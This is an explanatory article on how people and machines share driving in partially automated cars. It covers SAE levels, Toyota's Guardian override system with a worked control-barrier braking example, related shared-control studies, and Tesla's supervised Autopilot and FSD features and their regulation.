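# Primary and Secondary Drivers in Partially Automated Cars: Emergency Override and Constant Supervision

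## What it means to be the primary or secondary driver

In a partially automated car, a person and a machine both take part in the driving. The machine is a computer with cameras, radar or other sensors, connected to the steering, brakes and motor. Some of these machines drive for long stretches while the person watches. Others act for perhaps a second, when a crash is close, and the person does the rest of the driving. Carmakers build both kinds from much the same parts and often put both in the same car, but the person's job is very different with each.

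A woman driving on a motorway wants to move left. She checks her mirror, misses a motorcycle in the blind spot and starts to turn the wheel. The machine has detected the motorcycle and sounds a warning. She keeps turning, so a motor in the steering pulls the wheel back. The car stays in its lane, and a second later she is steering as before.

Now suppose the machine is driving. It has held the lane and kept its distance for twenty minutes when it begins the same move to the left, with the same motorcycle in the same place. This time the software fails to detect the motorcycle, so no warning sounds. The woman behind the wheel, who has been watching the road, sees the motorcycle and turns the wheel back, and again the car stays in its lane.

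Even when the outcome is the same, arrangements between a person and a driving machine can differ in who does most of the driving and who has final authority. These two facts are enough to describe most arrangements. The primary driver does most of the steering, braking and accelerating on a trip, while the secondary driver watches and acts on the primary driver's mistakes. Final authority is the power to have one's command take effect when the two drivers' commands differ.

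In the first telling, the car has an emergency override system: the woman is the primary driver, and the machine's pull on the wheel is an intervention. In the second, the car has a supervised system, so the machine is the primary driver and her turning the wheel against it is a driver override.

### The driving task and the SAE levels

Engineers and regulators mostly use different terms, which come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, an association of engineers that writes standards for vehicles. The taxonomy is based on the driving task, which is everything a driver does in real time to operate a car in traffic: steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The task doesn't include choosing the destination or the route.

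The levels describe how a person and a machine divide that task:

- At Level 0 the person performs all of it, though the car may warn or step in for a moment.
- At Level 1 the machine either steers or controls speed.
- At Level 2 it does both at once, while the person watches the road, supervises the machine and responds when it does something inappropriate.
- At Level 3 the machine performs the whole task under limited conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, and the person must take over when it issues a request.

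Levels 4 and 5 do not rely on a person to take over at all.

SAE International still calls the person at Level 2 "the driver", even if she has not touched a pedal for an hour, because she has to watch the road and complete the task. Under the definition above, the machine is the primary driver because it is steering and braking. The two usages are compatible because SAE assigns its title by duty, while "primary driver" depends on who or what is moving the controls.

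Level 3 is harder to classify because the person has a smaller job than a secondary driver. They need not supervise the car, only be receptive to a request to intervene. SAE International compares this to hearing a fire alarm, which a person can do without having monitored it. If the car makes an error and issues no request, no one is expected to notice.

People keep their assigned role even when they neglect it. A driver who stops looking at the road while using adaptive cruise control (a Level 1 feature that keeps a set distance to the car ahead) is still the driver. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the one who must respond. Testing a car also can't establish a feature's level, because SAE International bases the level on the manufacturer's design intent. A feature that performs badly therefore keeps its level.

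### Why the levels do not rank emergency override systems

SAE's levels cover only sustained automation, in which the machine keeps performing its part of the task both during and between events on the road. Anti-lock brakes, electronic stability control (which counters skids) and automatic emergency braking act only briefly, so SAE International holds that they are not classifiable "other than at Level 0". Ordinary cruise control can run for hours, but it is also Level 0 because it does not respond to a slower car ahead.

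The SAE levels sort systems by how they change the person's role, regardless of capability. A system that could brake, accelerate, swerve around a fallen ladder and recover from a skid better than a racing driver would still be Level 0, the same as a car with no such system, if it acted for two seconds a month. This is reasonable because a momentary intervention leaves the person with the whole driving task before and after it. SAE International points to a separate framework with categories for warnings, sustained automation and crash-avoidance interventions. The SAE levels subdivide only sustained automation.

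Toyota had this problem with Guardian, the emergency override system its research institute set out to develop. *As Early Autonomy Questions Roil the Industry, Toyota Hews to Driver-Enhancement Philosophy* quotes Ryan Eustice, the institute's head of automated driving, telling a 2018 conference that Guardian "doesn't really map onto the SAE definition". He explained that the definitions are about relieving the driver of the task for convenience, whereas Guardian keeps the driver driving. Eustice said Toyota wanted clear adherence to the definitions, and he was not asking SAE to change anything. Gill Pratt, the institute's chief executive, called Toyota's approach "a perpendicular axis to the levels" in *Toyota Takes Multi-Pronged Approach to Autonomoy*.

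SAE's levels measure how much of the driving task the machine takes over. Toyota's Guardian spectrum adds a second axis, which measures how many kinds of trouble the machine can rescue a person from while she continues to drive. In a white paper on automated driving, Toyota (2020) put lane departure alerts and automatic emergency braking at the modest end of this spectrum. It put the goal of a human-driven car that would never be responsible for causing a crash at the far end. Comparing two cars by SAE level therefore doesn't show a buyer where either one falls on the Guardian spectrum.

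SAE International states that its numbered levels of driving automation imply no order of merit or sophistication, and that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2. People in the industry have still tended to treat the levels as a ranking.

I

### Series, interleaved and parallel driving

The idea of a second axis goes back to *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt Delivers Keynote at 2016 GPU Technology Conference* (Pratt, 2016), a talk Pratt gave soon after joining Toyota from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. He described three ways two agents can work together, whether the agents are two people or a person and a machine.

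In series autonomy, one agent gives commands and the other carries them out. For example, a parent on a golf course tells a child where to hit the ball, the child swings, and the parent sees the result and gives a new instruction. In a car, the passenger names a destination and the machine drives there, as a chauffeur would.

In interleaved autonomy, the driver and the automation take turns driving, like a pilot and co-pilot who say "You have control" as they swap. For example, a driver switches on the automation and lets it drive for a while, then the automation hands back control because its sensors can no longer detect the surroundings well.

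In parallel autonomy, the driver and the system act at the same time, like a parent and child swinging the same golf club. Their efforts add up, and the child feels what a good swing is like. The parent uses less force as the child learns. Pratt's example from cars was anti-lock brakes. When a driver on ice keeps the pedal down, the system releases and reapplies the pressure, in effect pumping the brakes against her command.

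Pratt had seen the parallel mode work in a DARPA project with a quadriplegic woman who moved a robotic arm through an implant in her brain. The implant's signal had deteriorated over the years, and on her own she could not pick up a cube and place it in a box. When software inferred what she was trying to do and added small forces to the arm, she succeeded every time. She did not know when the help was on, and felt about equally responsible for the movement either way. One patient doing a slow task is weak evidence about motorways, but it explains why Pratt hoped to give drivers help that leaves them feeling that they are the ones acting.

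Toyota's chauffeur system has to drive 100 percent of the time, whereas Pratt guessed that its guardian system, which did not yet exist, would intervene "far less than 1 percent" of the time for a normal driver.

Two older terms, sharing control and trading control, partly overlap with these modes. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) is about remotely operated underwater machines. A human and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times. Pratt's interleaved mode is trading, and two pairs of hands on one golf club is sharing. The series mode fits neither term well, because the parent and the child are doing different tasks, one choosing the target and the other hitting the ball.

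Emergency override systems are harder to classify than Pratt's scheme suggests. Pratt filed them under parallel autonomy, yet also described a car that "temporarily took control and then handed it back to you", which is trading control in very short turns. Automatic emergency braking is much the same, since the machine brakes for a second or two and then the person has the car again. By 2020 Toyota was describing Guardian as a near-seamless blend of the driver's and the system's inputs, in contrast to switching between them. That is closer to sharing control. Whether a system trades or shares control also affects its place on SAE's scale. A system that adjusted the driver's steering all the way down a mountain road would be hard to call momentary, so its place at Level 0 would be open to argument.

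### Who drives, who watches and who acts last

The table applies the two questions to six common arrangements, with a column for watching because Level 3 separates that job from the others. In haptic shared control (fourth row), as with the golf club, the person and the machine both apply force to the steering wheel continuously, and each senses the other's force.

| Arrangement | Who drives most | Who watches | Who acts last, by design |
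|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-lock brakes (Level 0) | Person | Machine, for locking wheels only | Machine, over brake pressure during a skid |
| Automatic emergency braking (Level 0) | Person | Machine, for obstacles ahead | Machine, while it brakes, unless the design lets the person cancel |
| Guardian (Level 0 if its interventions are momentary) | Person | Machine, for hazards around the car | Machine, when a crash or loss of control is near |
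| Haptic shared control | Both at once | Both | Usually the person, who can overpower the motor |
| Level 2 | Machine | Person | Person |
| Level 3 | Machine | Machine, with the person on call | Person |

The Guardian row needs explaining because Toyota writes that the human driver "retains control". According to the same passage, the system translates her commands to keep the car within a safety envelope, the set of speeds, positions and steering angles from which a crash can still be avoided. If she commands something outside the envelope, the car does something else. She drives nearly all the time but does not have final authority at the edge of the envelope, and "retains control" blurs this distinction. SAE International strongly discourages using "control" to describe the roles of driver and machine, largely because the word has too many technical, legal and popular meanings.

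In the Level 2 and Level 3 rows, the person acts last because the machine must disengage immediately when she requests it. At Level 3 this follows from her duty to take over. A suspension part might break without the machine detecting it, and she must be able to respond without delay. From Level 4 upwards, the machine may delay disengaging. SAE International gives two examples. A car in a tight curve may return the steering gradually, as the person shows through the wheel that she is fully engaged again. A car in a fast, tightly spaced convoy may leave the convoy before disengaging, because a human driver might not be able to hold such small gaps safely.

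Final authority can belong to the primary driver rather than the secondary one. In the Level 4 convoy, the machine does the driving and, for a while, also has final authority. In a car whose only aid is a blind-spot warning light, the person does all the driving and has final authority, since she can ignore the light and the machine cannot stop her.

### Several arrangements in one car

These arrangements apply to individual features, and one car can have many features. SAE International describes a vehicle with Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway feature, a Level 3 traffic jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. Its owner can also drive it with all of these switched off. The features engage one after another, so the car's level at any moment is that of the feature in use. Crash-avoidance systems can be present alongside any of these features.

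The roles may therefore swap several times on an ordinary commute. A man driving out of town with automatic emergency braking as a backup is the primary driver. When he switches on a Level 2 feature on the motorway, he becomes the secondary driver and must supervise the system. When he takes over at the exit, he becomes the primary driver again. The division of control can also differ between parts of the driving task. With haptic shared control for steering and adaptive cruise control for speed, he shares control of the steering with the car and trades control of the speed.

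The primary driver that a guardian protects can also be a machine. Toyota planned to fit Guardian to its e-Palette, an electric vehicle for ride-sharing and deliveries, regardless of which company's automated driving system a fleet buyer chose to install. That system would drive, and Guardian would stand by to correct it.

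## How an emergency override system decides when to intervene

An emergency override system leaves nearly all the driving to the person, so it should rarely intervene. Many times a second, it calculates whether the car could still avoid a crash if it did what the driver is asking for. If so, the system carries out the driver's command; if not, it sends a different command to the steering, brakes or motor. Its designers have to decide in advance how close to a crash the car must come before the system intervenes, and how much its command may differ from the driver's.

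### Guardian's steps, from sensing to handback

Toyota has described Guardian mostly in speeches, press releases and demonstrations. The public account of its design has gaps, but the order of events is clear enough. Suppose a driver in the United States is about to turn left across oncoming traffic. This was one of the first situations Toyota used to test the idea, according to MIT Technology Review's *Toyota Tests Backseat-Driver Software That Could Take Control in Dangerous Moments*.

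Radar and other sensors outside the car track the oncoming traffic, while cameras in the cabin follow the driver's head movements and gaze. From this data, the software estimates where the other cars are going and whether the driver has seen them. In those early trials, Toyota tested only how the software assessed the hazard and the driver's awareness of it. The software did not yet act on the controls.

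Suppose the driver starts to pull out in front of a car she hasn't noticed. The software compares her command with the safety envelope and detects that it would take the car outside. Toyota borrowed this step from modern fighter jets, in which the pilot moves the stick and a flight control system translates the pilot's intent thousands of times a second to keep the aircraft stable and within its envelope (Toyota Research Institute, 2019). A jet's envelope follows from the physics of flight, but a car's also depends on where the road goes, who else is on it and what they will do next. Ryan Eustice called this "a much harder problem on the ground" in *As Early Autonomy Questions Roil the Industry, Toyota Hews to Driver-Enhancement Philosophy*.

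Avinash Balachandran, who has led the institute's research on interactive driving, says in MIT Department of Mechanical Engineering's *Driving a human-machine collaboration* that recognising objects is the better-defined problem, and that there is a lot more uncertainty in how the car itself will move during an extreme manoeuvre. He adds that in both areas, reaching 90 percent capability is relatively easy, but going from there to 100 is very hard.

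When the software finds a problem, Guardian warns the driver and, if necessary, corrects her. Pratt (2019), in *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2019 CES*, called the correction "blended envelope control" and stressed that it is "not a discrete on-off switch between the human and the machine". He said the driver feels fully in control most of the time. As she nears the edge of the envelope, the machine begins to nudge her back towards a safe corridor.

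The last step is an alert that prompts the driver to take control again after the correction. John Leonard, an MIT professor who has worked on Guardian at the institute, showed an audience a version in which the system drove the car and would "offer at some point to give it back to you", provided the driver was alert.

The system can blend its steering with the driver's when she is awake and steering a little wide. If she has fallen asleep, she provides no steering input to blend, so the system has to do all the steering until she wakes up or the car stops.

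### What Toyota showed on the test track

Toyota Research Institute's *TRI Releases Video Showing First Demonstration of Guardian and Chauffeur Autonomous Vehicle* describes two closed-course tests from Toyota's first public demonstration of Guardian. The test car had a second steering wheel and set of pedals on the passenger's side so that engineers could try out ways of passing control back and forth. In the sleeping-driver test, the driver closes his eyes as the car approaches a bend and doesn't steer, so Guardian steers for him. In the other, the vehicle ahead swerves to reveal debris that the driver could not have seen. Guardian steers around it and keeps control until the driver can take over.

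In the harder 2019 demonstrations, a vehicle pulled out from behind a row of parked cars too suddenly for any car to stop in its lane. The next lane was clear only briefly. Guardian sounded a warning, swerved into the gap and quickly returned to the original lane because there was an obstruction ahead in the new lane.

Another demonstration recreated a real crash from the summer of 2018, when three cars crashed around one of the institute's test cars in the left-most lane of Interstate 80 in California. No one was hurt. A person was driving the test car with the automation off, but its sensors were recording. Engineers built a simulation from the recordings, then restaged the scene on a test track with real vehicles and a soft dummy car. Guardian's best option was to accelerate away from the vehicles closing in on the test car. Pratt noted that this might also have left the other drivers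 more room, and called the idea "Altruistic Guardian".

Automatic emergency braking could not have done this, because it can only slow the car. Toyota's public page *Automated Driving* draws the same contrast and states that Guardian uses "the full range of driving actions". Eustice has given a similar example of a car that is about to be hit from the side at a junction and should accelerate out of the way.

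Pratt also described a driver weaving through a slalom of cones. He said she can easily clip a cone with Guardian off, but with it on she never clips one or skids, whatever she does with the controls.

These demonstrations are good evidence that the car can carry out the manoeuvres, but weak evidence about how it would perform on ordinary roads, because Toyota chose the scenes and, in the Interstate 80 case, its engineers had already studied that crash. Pratt gave no figures for how often Guardian failed, or for how often it swerved or braked when the driver didn't need help. The rate of unnecessary interventions matters a great deal because the system runs on every trip but is needed on very few.

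### The minimal-intervention rule

Engineers who build these systems mostly follow the same principle, which is that the machine should change the driver's command by the smallest amount that keeps the car safe. Let u_driver be the driver's command, such as a certain acceleration, and let u be the command that the car carries out. The machine then solves a small problem many times a second:

choose u to minimise (u − u_driver)², subject to the car staying inside the safety envelope.

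If the driver's command is safe, the best choice is u = u_driver, which makes the squared difference zero, and the car does what she asked. If her command is unsafe, the machine picks the nearest safe command. The rule does not depend on where she is going or how a good driver would take the bend. She can drive slowly, sportily or aimlessly, and the machine does not interfere until she reaches the edge of the envelope.

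When there is more than one control, the machine adds the squared differences for all of them. The designers must decide how much braking counts as equal to a given amount of steering. That choice affects whether the car tends to swerve or to slow down when either would work.

A car heading at 50 km/h towards a wall five metres away is already outside the envelope, because it can no longer avoid a collision. Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019) use the standard term for this situation, an inevitable collision state, in *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control*. The constraint has to keep the car out of all such states, so the system must look ahead to intervene before the car enters one.

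One method looks ahead by brute force. At each step, a graphics processor predicts where more than 10,000 possible commands would lead and discards those that end in a crash. The system then applies the remaining command closest to the person's. Twenty people tried this in two simulations, a balancing robot and a racing car on a narrow road, where their only task was to avoid falling over or leaving the road. In both, people stayed safe significantly more often and for longer with the help. They also reported little frustration. The benefit was smaller with the car, probably because most people already know roughly how to drive one.

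Broad and colleagues also reported two problems that would matter on a real road. First, the software assumes that the driver will hold nearly the same command throughout the period it predicts. If a driver heads for the outside of a bend, intending to turn in a moment later, the software therefore predicts that she will leave the road and may reject a safe command. Second, some people were much less cautious when they had help, and deliberately drove at the edge of safety to see whether the system would intervene.

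### A worked example

A control barrier function does the same job as trying thousands of commands, but uses a formula that takes less computing. The function, usually written h, measures the car's safety margin. It is positive inside the envelope and zero at its edge. The system lets h shrink only at a limited rate, and the limit gets tighter as h gets smaller, so the car can approach the edge quickly from far away but only slowly once it is close.

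Take a car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, towards a stopped obstacle. It can brake at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. Its stopping distance is v²/(2 × 8), or about 12.1 m, so its margin is

h = distance − v²/(2 × 8).

Suppose the designers let h shrink no faster than h per second, so that a margin of 10 m may fall at no more than 10 m per second. The distance to the obstacle falls by v metres every second. If the car also accelerates at u, its stopping distance grows by v × u/8 metres every second. The two together must not exceed h, which after some rearranging gives

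u ≤ 8 × (h/v − 1).

At 30 m from the obstacle, h is 17.9 m and the rule allows any acceleration up to about +2.3 m/s². If the driver is accelerating at +1 m/s², the system passes her command through unchanged. At 20 m, h is 7.9 m and the limit has dropped to about −3.4 m/s², so the car must brake at least that hard. If she is still asking for +1 m/s², the system applies −3.4 m/s², the nearest permitted command. If she is already braking at 5 m/s², it does not intervene.

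| Distance to the obstacle at 50 km/h | Margin h | Limit on acceleration | What happens to a driver's +1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 17.9 m | +2.3 m/s² | Passes unchanged |
| 25 m | 12.9 m | −0.5 m/s² | Becomes very light braking |
| 20 m | 7.9 m | −3.4 m/s² | Becomes firm braking |
| 15 m | 2.9 m | −6.3 m/s² | Becomes hard braking |
| 12.1 m | 0 m | −8 m/s² | Becomes full braking |

Each row assumes the car reaches that distance still doing 50 km/h, though in practice the machine would have slowed it earlier. If the machine intervenes at 20 m and the driver keeps her foot on the accelerator, the braking builds from 3.4 to about 5.8 m/s² over the next second and a half, then eases off as the car slows. It stays below the car's maximum of 8 m/s² throughout. With blending, the correction starts small and grows with the danger.

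In the same example, a wet road might limit the car's braking to 5 m/s², which raises its stopping distance to 19.3 m. At 20 m from the obstacle, the true margin is 0.7 m, but software that still assumes a dry road computes 7.9 m. The car can therefore crash even when the formula is right, because errors in the estimates of grip, speed and distance make h wrong. Designers usually add a buffer for this reason. Broad and colleagues set their safety boundary short of the real one and tuned the gap by hand.

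One number can describe the safety margin to a stopped obstacle on a straight road, but a skid requires more. In *Control Barrier Functions for Shared Control and Vehicle Safety*, Dallas, Talbot and colleagues (2025) use the sideslip angle (the angle between where the car points and where it is travelling) and the yaw rate (how fast it is rotating). They plot one against the other and draw an ellipse around states from which the car can recover. The barrier function keeps the car's state inside the ellipse while the person steers. Most of the team works at Toyota Research Institute, so this is a fairly direct continuation of the research behind Guardian. Vörös, Li and colleagues (2025), from the University of Michigan and the same institute, explain that the practical reason for using barrier functions is that they need less computing than the main alternative, model predictive control, while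 still offering formal safety guarantees. Model predictive control plans a whole stretch of driving afresh at every step.

### Too early or too late

When the machine intervenes depends on how fast the designers allow h to shrink. The worked example set the limit at h per second. Suppose again that the driver is doing 50 km/h and accelerating at +1. With half that limit, the machine begins to change her command 43 m from the obstacle. With the original limit it begins at 28 m, and with double the limit at 20 m. A system that waits until the margin is gone begins at 12 m and has to brake as hard as it can.

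At 43 m, an attentive driver has about three seconds left and may well be about to brake or change lanes, so a system that intervenes at this distance will often correct people who didn't need it. If it waits until 12 m, it will almost never intervene unnecessarily, but it will hit the obstacle whenever the road is a little slippery or the sensors are a fraction of a second late, since at that speed the car travels 7 m in half a second. No intervention distance eliminates both kinds of error. Better sensing and prediction reduce them, and the chosen distance determines how the remaining errors are split between needless interventions and crashes the system fails to prevent.

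Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that intervening when a driver has read the situation correctly would undermine her trust and could even cause new kinds of accidents. The driver may also fight the correction or switch the system off. The system must also meet a "do no harm" standard, because overriding a careful driver can cause a crash she would otherwise have avoided.

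Naser, Dorhout and colleagues, in *A Parallel Autonomy Research Platform*, built an early car on this principle at MIT, with some funding from Toyota Research Institute, and used it to test a simple threshold for intervening. They spliced into the cables between the controls and computers of a 2015 Toyota Prius V so that a circuit board could either pass on the driver's signals or replace them with imitations. Laser scanners monitored a zone around the car's path. The zone grew with the car's speed, and an obstacle inside it lowered the maximum safe speed. If the driver exceeded that speed, or turned the wheel too far from the angle the software recommended, the system took over until the car was back within limits.

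On closed tracks, the system prevented the driver from leaving the path or continuing to drive too fast. But it repeatedly took control and gave it back, because a driver who keeps pressing the accelerator soon exceeds the limit again. Each switch also made an audible click. The team planned to fix this with hysteresis, using one threshold for taking control and a different one for returning it. After the system braked, the car needed about half a second to slow to the safe speed, and the published speed test stayed below about 13 km/h. The team had not yet run a study with ordinary drivers.

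Naser and colleagues argued that an override system can always do nothing when it is uncertain how to act, which should leave the car no worse off than with the driver alone. This holds only when the software detects its own uncertainty. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) points to the Boeing 737 MAX, in which an automatic system acted on faulty sensor data and repeatedly intervened against the pilots, with catastrophic results. The software had not registered any uncertainty. The controller proposed in that paper is always permitted to disengage, but this helps only if something triggers it to do so.

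*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025), a study by Princeton University and Toyota Research Institute, is the best test of early, gradual correction against late, complete correction. In a racing simulator with a real steering wheel and pedals, 83 volunteers each drove a virtual BMW around the Silverstone circuit and tried to overtake a slower Mazda. One group had no help. The second had a last-resort filter, which left the driver alone until the margin reached zero and then replaced her command with the best escape manoeuvre available. The third had a filter that followed the minimal-intervention rule and limited how much of the margin the car could lose in each step. All the volunteers were told that they might get help from an AI, so this belief could not by itself explain the differences between the groups.

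A racing car is too complicated for the margin to be calculated as in the worked example, so the team trained a neural network to estimate it. The network took in 133 numbers describing the car, the track and the nearest opponent, and estimated how close the car would come to the track edge or the opponent if driven as well as possible from then on. Training took more than three weeks and 12.8 million steps of simulated driving. Both filters used the same network, so they differed only in how they turned its estimate into a command.

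The gradual filter made driving safer than no help at all, and drivers were more satisfied, with no loss of comfort or sense of control. Compared with the last-resort filter, it gave drivers more control, comfort and satisfaction, and it prevented failures at least as well. This strongly supports blending, at least when the software has good information. In the simulator it had very good information, because it received the positions of the car and its opponent directly and never had to detect a pedestrian in the rain. The seat also didn't move, so the team had to judge comfort from the recorded motion and from how smooth the drive seemed. The volunteers were concentrating on a race, so they poorly represent tired commuters. Oh and colleagues state that any theoretical guarantee depends on the network's estimate being valid, which they did not set out to prove.

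### Estimating attention and intent

Guardian has cameras in the cabin to estimate the driver's attention, which affects how early it should intervene. Two drivers can be 30 m from the same obstacle at the same speed, one watching it and moving her foot to the brake while the other looks at her phone. A system that measures only distance and speed has to use the same compromise threshold for both. If it also estimates attention, it can act early for the distracted driver and hold back for the attentive one.

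Toyota initially planned for the car to act if the driver did not look ready to act herself. Eustice also suggested that the car could explain an intervention to the driver afterwards, or tell her about a close call when it had not intervened. That might make the threshold easier for drivers to tolerate, though he said Toyota would need many studies of how people accept such a system.

Gaze alone, however, doesn't show whether a driver is ready to respond. She can look at a cyclist without registering him, or see him and have no hand free for the wheel. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026), a review of research on driving software that reasons and talks with the driver, therefore distinguishes between attention, comprehension and readiness to take control. *Driver-WM* (2026) adds that the driver's present state isn't enough to predict what she will do, because her response also depends on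 the car's next move. Sudden braking may make her brace or grab the wheel, while gentle braking may make her look up. The model predicts her posture, hand movements and attention over the following moments, so that planning software could compare manoeuvres by the reaction each is likely to produce.

The driver's intent matters most when there are two safe ways to avoid a collision. Suppose a driver is heading for a slower car and could pass it on either side. The minimal-intervention rule picks the correction closest to her steering at that instant, which may be to the right even if she is about to go left. She and the system would then steer against each other just as she needs to avoid the car.

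DeCastro, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Dreaming to Assist*, trained an assistant to infer what the driver is trying to do and help with it. They penalised large interventions to encourage small corrections. In simulated races, some drivers wanted to overtake and others to stay behind; in a separate test, some preferred to be on the left of the opponent and others on the right. On a section with sharp bends, the assistant increased average progress along the track by 72 for drivers who wanted to pass and 61 for those who wanted to stay behind, on the study's own scale. An otherwise similar assistant that didn't infer intent reduced progress by 11 and 21 respectively. The results varied a lot between drivers, and collisions fell in some tests and rose in others. All the drivers were computer programs with a single fixed aim, whereas a real person might change their mind about overtaking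 partway through a bend.

Another approach avoids guessing the person's goal. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024), the machine steps in only when its action is better than the person's for every goal the person might have. If going left suits one goal and going right suits another, it doesn't intervene. It does act if the person is about to flip the vehicle over, because that serves no goal. Eight people tried this in Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a rocket between two flags. They succeeded 14 percent of the time alone, 68.2 percent with a copilot that adjusted every command, and 91.7 percent with the selective copilot.

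However, people crashed more often with the selective copilot (8.2 percent of attempts) than with the constant one (3.6 percent). The constant copilot avoided some of those crashes by preventing people from landing or by setting them down in the wrong place. A failed landing has minor consequences in a game, so the selective version is clearly better there. In a car, where a crash is far worse than a missed turning, the choice would be less obvious.

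### What became of Guardian

In 2019, Pratt announced that Toyota would build Guardian and offer it to the rest of the industry, under the slogan "Guardian for all". Toyota appears never to have sold a system under that name, and still says on its public page on automated driving that it is "developing" Guardian.

Cost is probably part of the reason. In December 2019, Pratt wrote that Toyota still needed breakthroughs in performance relative to hardware cost before it could put such systems in more cars. A guardian that handles the parked-row scene needs sensors covering all directions and has to predict what other people will do, which takes much of the equipment of a self-driving car. Buyers would be paying for that equipment even though they might notice the system only once a year.

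The research continued under other names. In November 2023 the Toyota Research Institute invited reporters to a racetrack in California, where they rode in a car that avoided obstacles at speed and practised controlling a skid with help from AI. The Robot Report's *Toyota Research Institute emphasizes safety of AI-assisted driving* (2023) also describes Driving Sensei, a concept that combines AI instruction with help at the controls. These were all research vehicles and simulators. In April 2026 Toyota described Drive Sync Assist, a system at Woven City, its test town in Japan, that adjusts its help to the driver's needs and the surroundings.

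Some simpler functions that overlap with Guardian have reached production cars. By 2019 automatic emergency braking was standard on nearly every model Toyota sold in the United States. Toyota had begun that programme about three years earlier, when Guardian was barely under way, so it can't be counted as a result of Guardian. The production feature most like Guardian is probably Proactive Driving Assist, which Toyota introduced in the early 2020s as part of a package of driver aids. It brakes gently for bends and slower traffic, and can steer slightly away from a pedestrian or cyclist while the person keeps driving. It is much milder than the system in the demonstrations and won't swerve into the next lane or accelerate to avoid a crash.

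Other carmakers are working on parts of the same idea. In October 2026, Subaru showed experimental cars that can guide themselves to a safe place at the roadside if the driver becomes incapacitated, and it plans to produce the system by the late 2020s, according to News On Japan's *Subaru Unveils Advanced Driver Assistance System*.

Toyota's own next big step is in the other direction, towards cars in which the machine is the primary driver and the person has to supervise it. In August 2026 it announced that from 2028 it would equip private cars with what it calls a Level 2++ system. News On Japan's *Toyota Targets Autonomous Driving From 2028* reports that the cars will need almost no manual operation and will allow hands-off driving on ordinary roads. Loupia (2026), in *Toyota veut des voitures capables de presque conduire toutes seules dès 2028*, adds that Toyota will keep the AI within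 guardrails and will not leave everything to a single learned system.

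## How a supervised system divides the driving and hands it back

Toyota plans to sell its new supervised system from 2028, but Tesla has sold such systems for more than ten years.

### What Autopilot and Full Self-Driving do

Tesla's Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which matches the speed of the car in front, with Autosteer, which keeps the car centred in its lane (Electrek, *Tesla cuts standard Autopilot, paywalls basic safety feature behind FSD subscription*, 2026). Cruise control alone is Level 1, and adding Autosteer makes it Level 2. The person still has to stop at red lights and make the turns.

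Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can follow a navigation route from start to finish, changing lanes, turning at junctions and stopping at traffic lights. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), writes in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) that FSD relies exclusively on cameras. The software uses their images to detect traffic signals, vehicles, pedestrians and the road itself, then projects a path for the car to follow. FSD is still Level 2, because a person has to supervise it for the whole trip.

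The driver switches either system on with a stalk or button at the steering wheel, depending on the model. Recent versions of FSD also have a start button on the touchscreen. To switch the system off, she uses the same stalk or button, presses the brake or turns the wheel firmly.

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, has approved FSD in the Netherlands but stresses that a car with FSD is not self-driving. The driver may take her hands off the wheel, but she must be able to take hold of it immediately. Sensors monitor her eyes and hands, and if she is repeatedly inattentive, she temporarily loses access to the system.

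### What Tesla sells under which name

For nearly seven years, Tesla included Autopilot with every car. In January 2026 it removed Autosteer from new Model 3 and Model Y orders in North America, so buyers who want the car to steer must now subscribe to FSD for $99 a month. Tesla also stopped selling the Autopilot and Enhanced Autopilot packages in the United States and Canada, CBT News reports. FSD has been sold only by subscription since February, according to Edmunds' *Tesla Kills Autopilot in the United States*.

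A new Model 3 is therefore a Level 1 car unless the buyer subscribes, in which case it can drive across a city. Tesla no longer offers these buyers anything in between, although many older cars still have Autopilot.

The Dutch approval, dated 10 April 2026, is provisional, according to Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency. It covers only the Netherlands unless other countries recognise it or the member states of the European Union vote to extend it to all of them. In October, while seeking those approvals, Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. European regulators had called the old name misleading because the system needs constant supervision, according to The News International's *Tesla renames 'full self-driving' to 'assisted driving' in Europe* (2026). RDW approved the new name for the car's display, the manual and all other information for the driver.

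Schock (2026), in *Tesla nennt FSD in Europa jetzt „Assisted Driving“*, reports that the American name is still Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and expected the EU vote in December at the earliest. RDW warns that European and American cars also run different software versions, which are not comparable one-to-one. A crash record from Texas is therefore only a rough guide to how the system performs in Rotterdam.

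### What the person still has to do

The person supervising has to watch the road, judge whether the machine has detected a hazard, decide whether to act, and act. Someone driving an ordinary car does all of these except judge what the machine has detected. That judgment is difficult because the supervisor can see the road but not the software's estimates.

Suppose a driver is supervising a car at 110 km/h on a dry motorway, and a stationary queue is ahead. To stop smoothly, at about 3 m/s², the car must start braking 156 m before the queue. If it brakes as hard as it can, at 8 m/s², it can start as late as about 58 m before the queue. The car covers the distance between those two points in 3.2 seconds. In that time the driver has to notice that the car isn't slowing, conclude that it isn't going to, and press the brake. On a wet road, where the car can brake at only 5 m/s², the driver has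 about two seconds.

The driver could brake earlier, but then she would often correct a car that was about to brake anyway. Guardian's designers can use measurements and tests to settle the same trade-off in advance, but she has to judge it by eye each time.

The car's screen helps the supervising driver somewhat by showing the vehicles and lanes that the software has detected. If a lorry on the road is missing from the screen, something may be wrong. But she has to look away from the road to check, and the car may not brake for a lorry even if the screen shows it.

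Tesla's public messages have sometimes made the person's job sound much smaller. In its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA lists 15 examples and asks Tesla whether each one implies more automation than the system has. In one, a user asked whether he could text while using FSD, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Musk also shared a video of a driver making espresso and leaning back until the steering wheel was out of reach. NHTSA asks Tesla to list every activity it considers acceptable while FSD is driving. A driver who believed these posts could reasonably conclude that she didn't have to watch the road continuously, but she can't do the other three tasks without watching.

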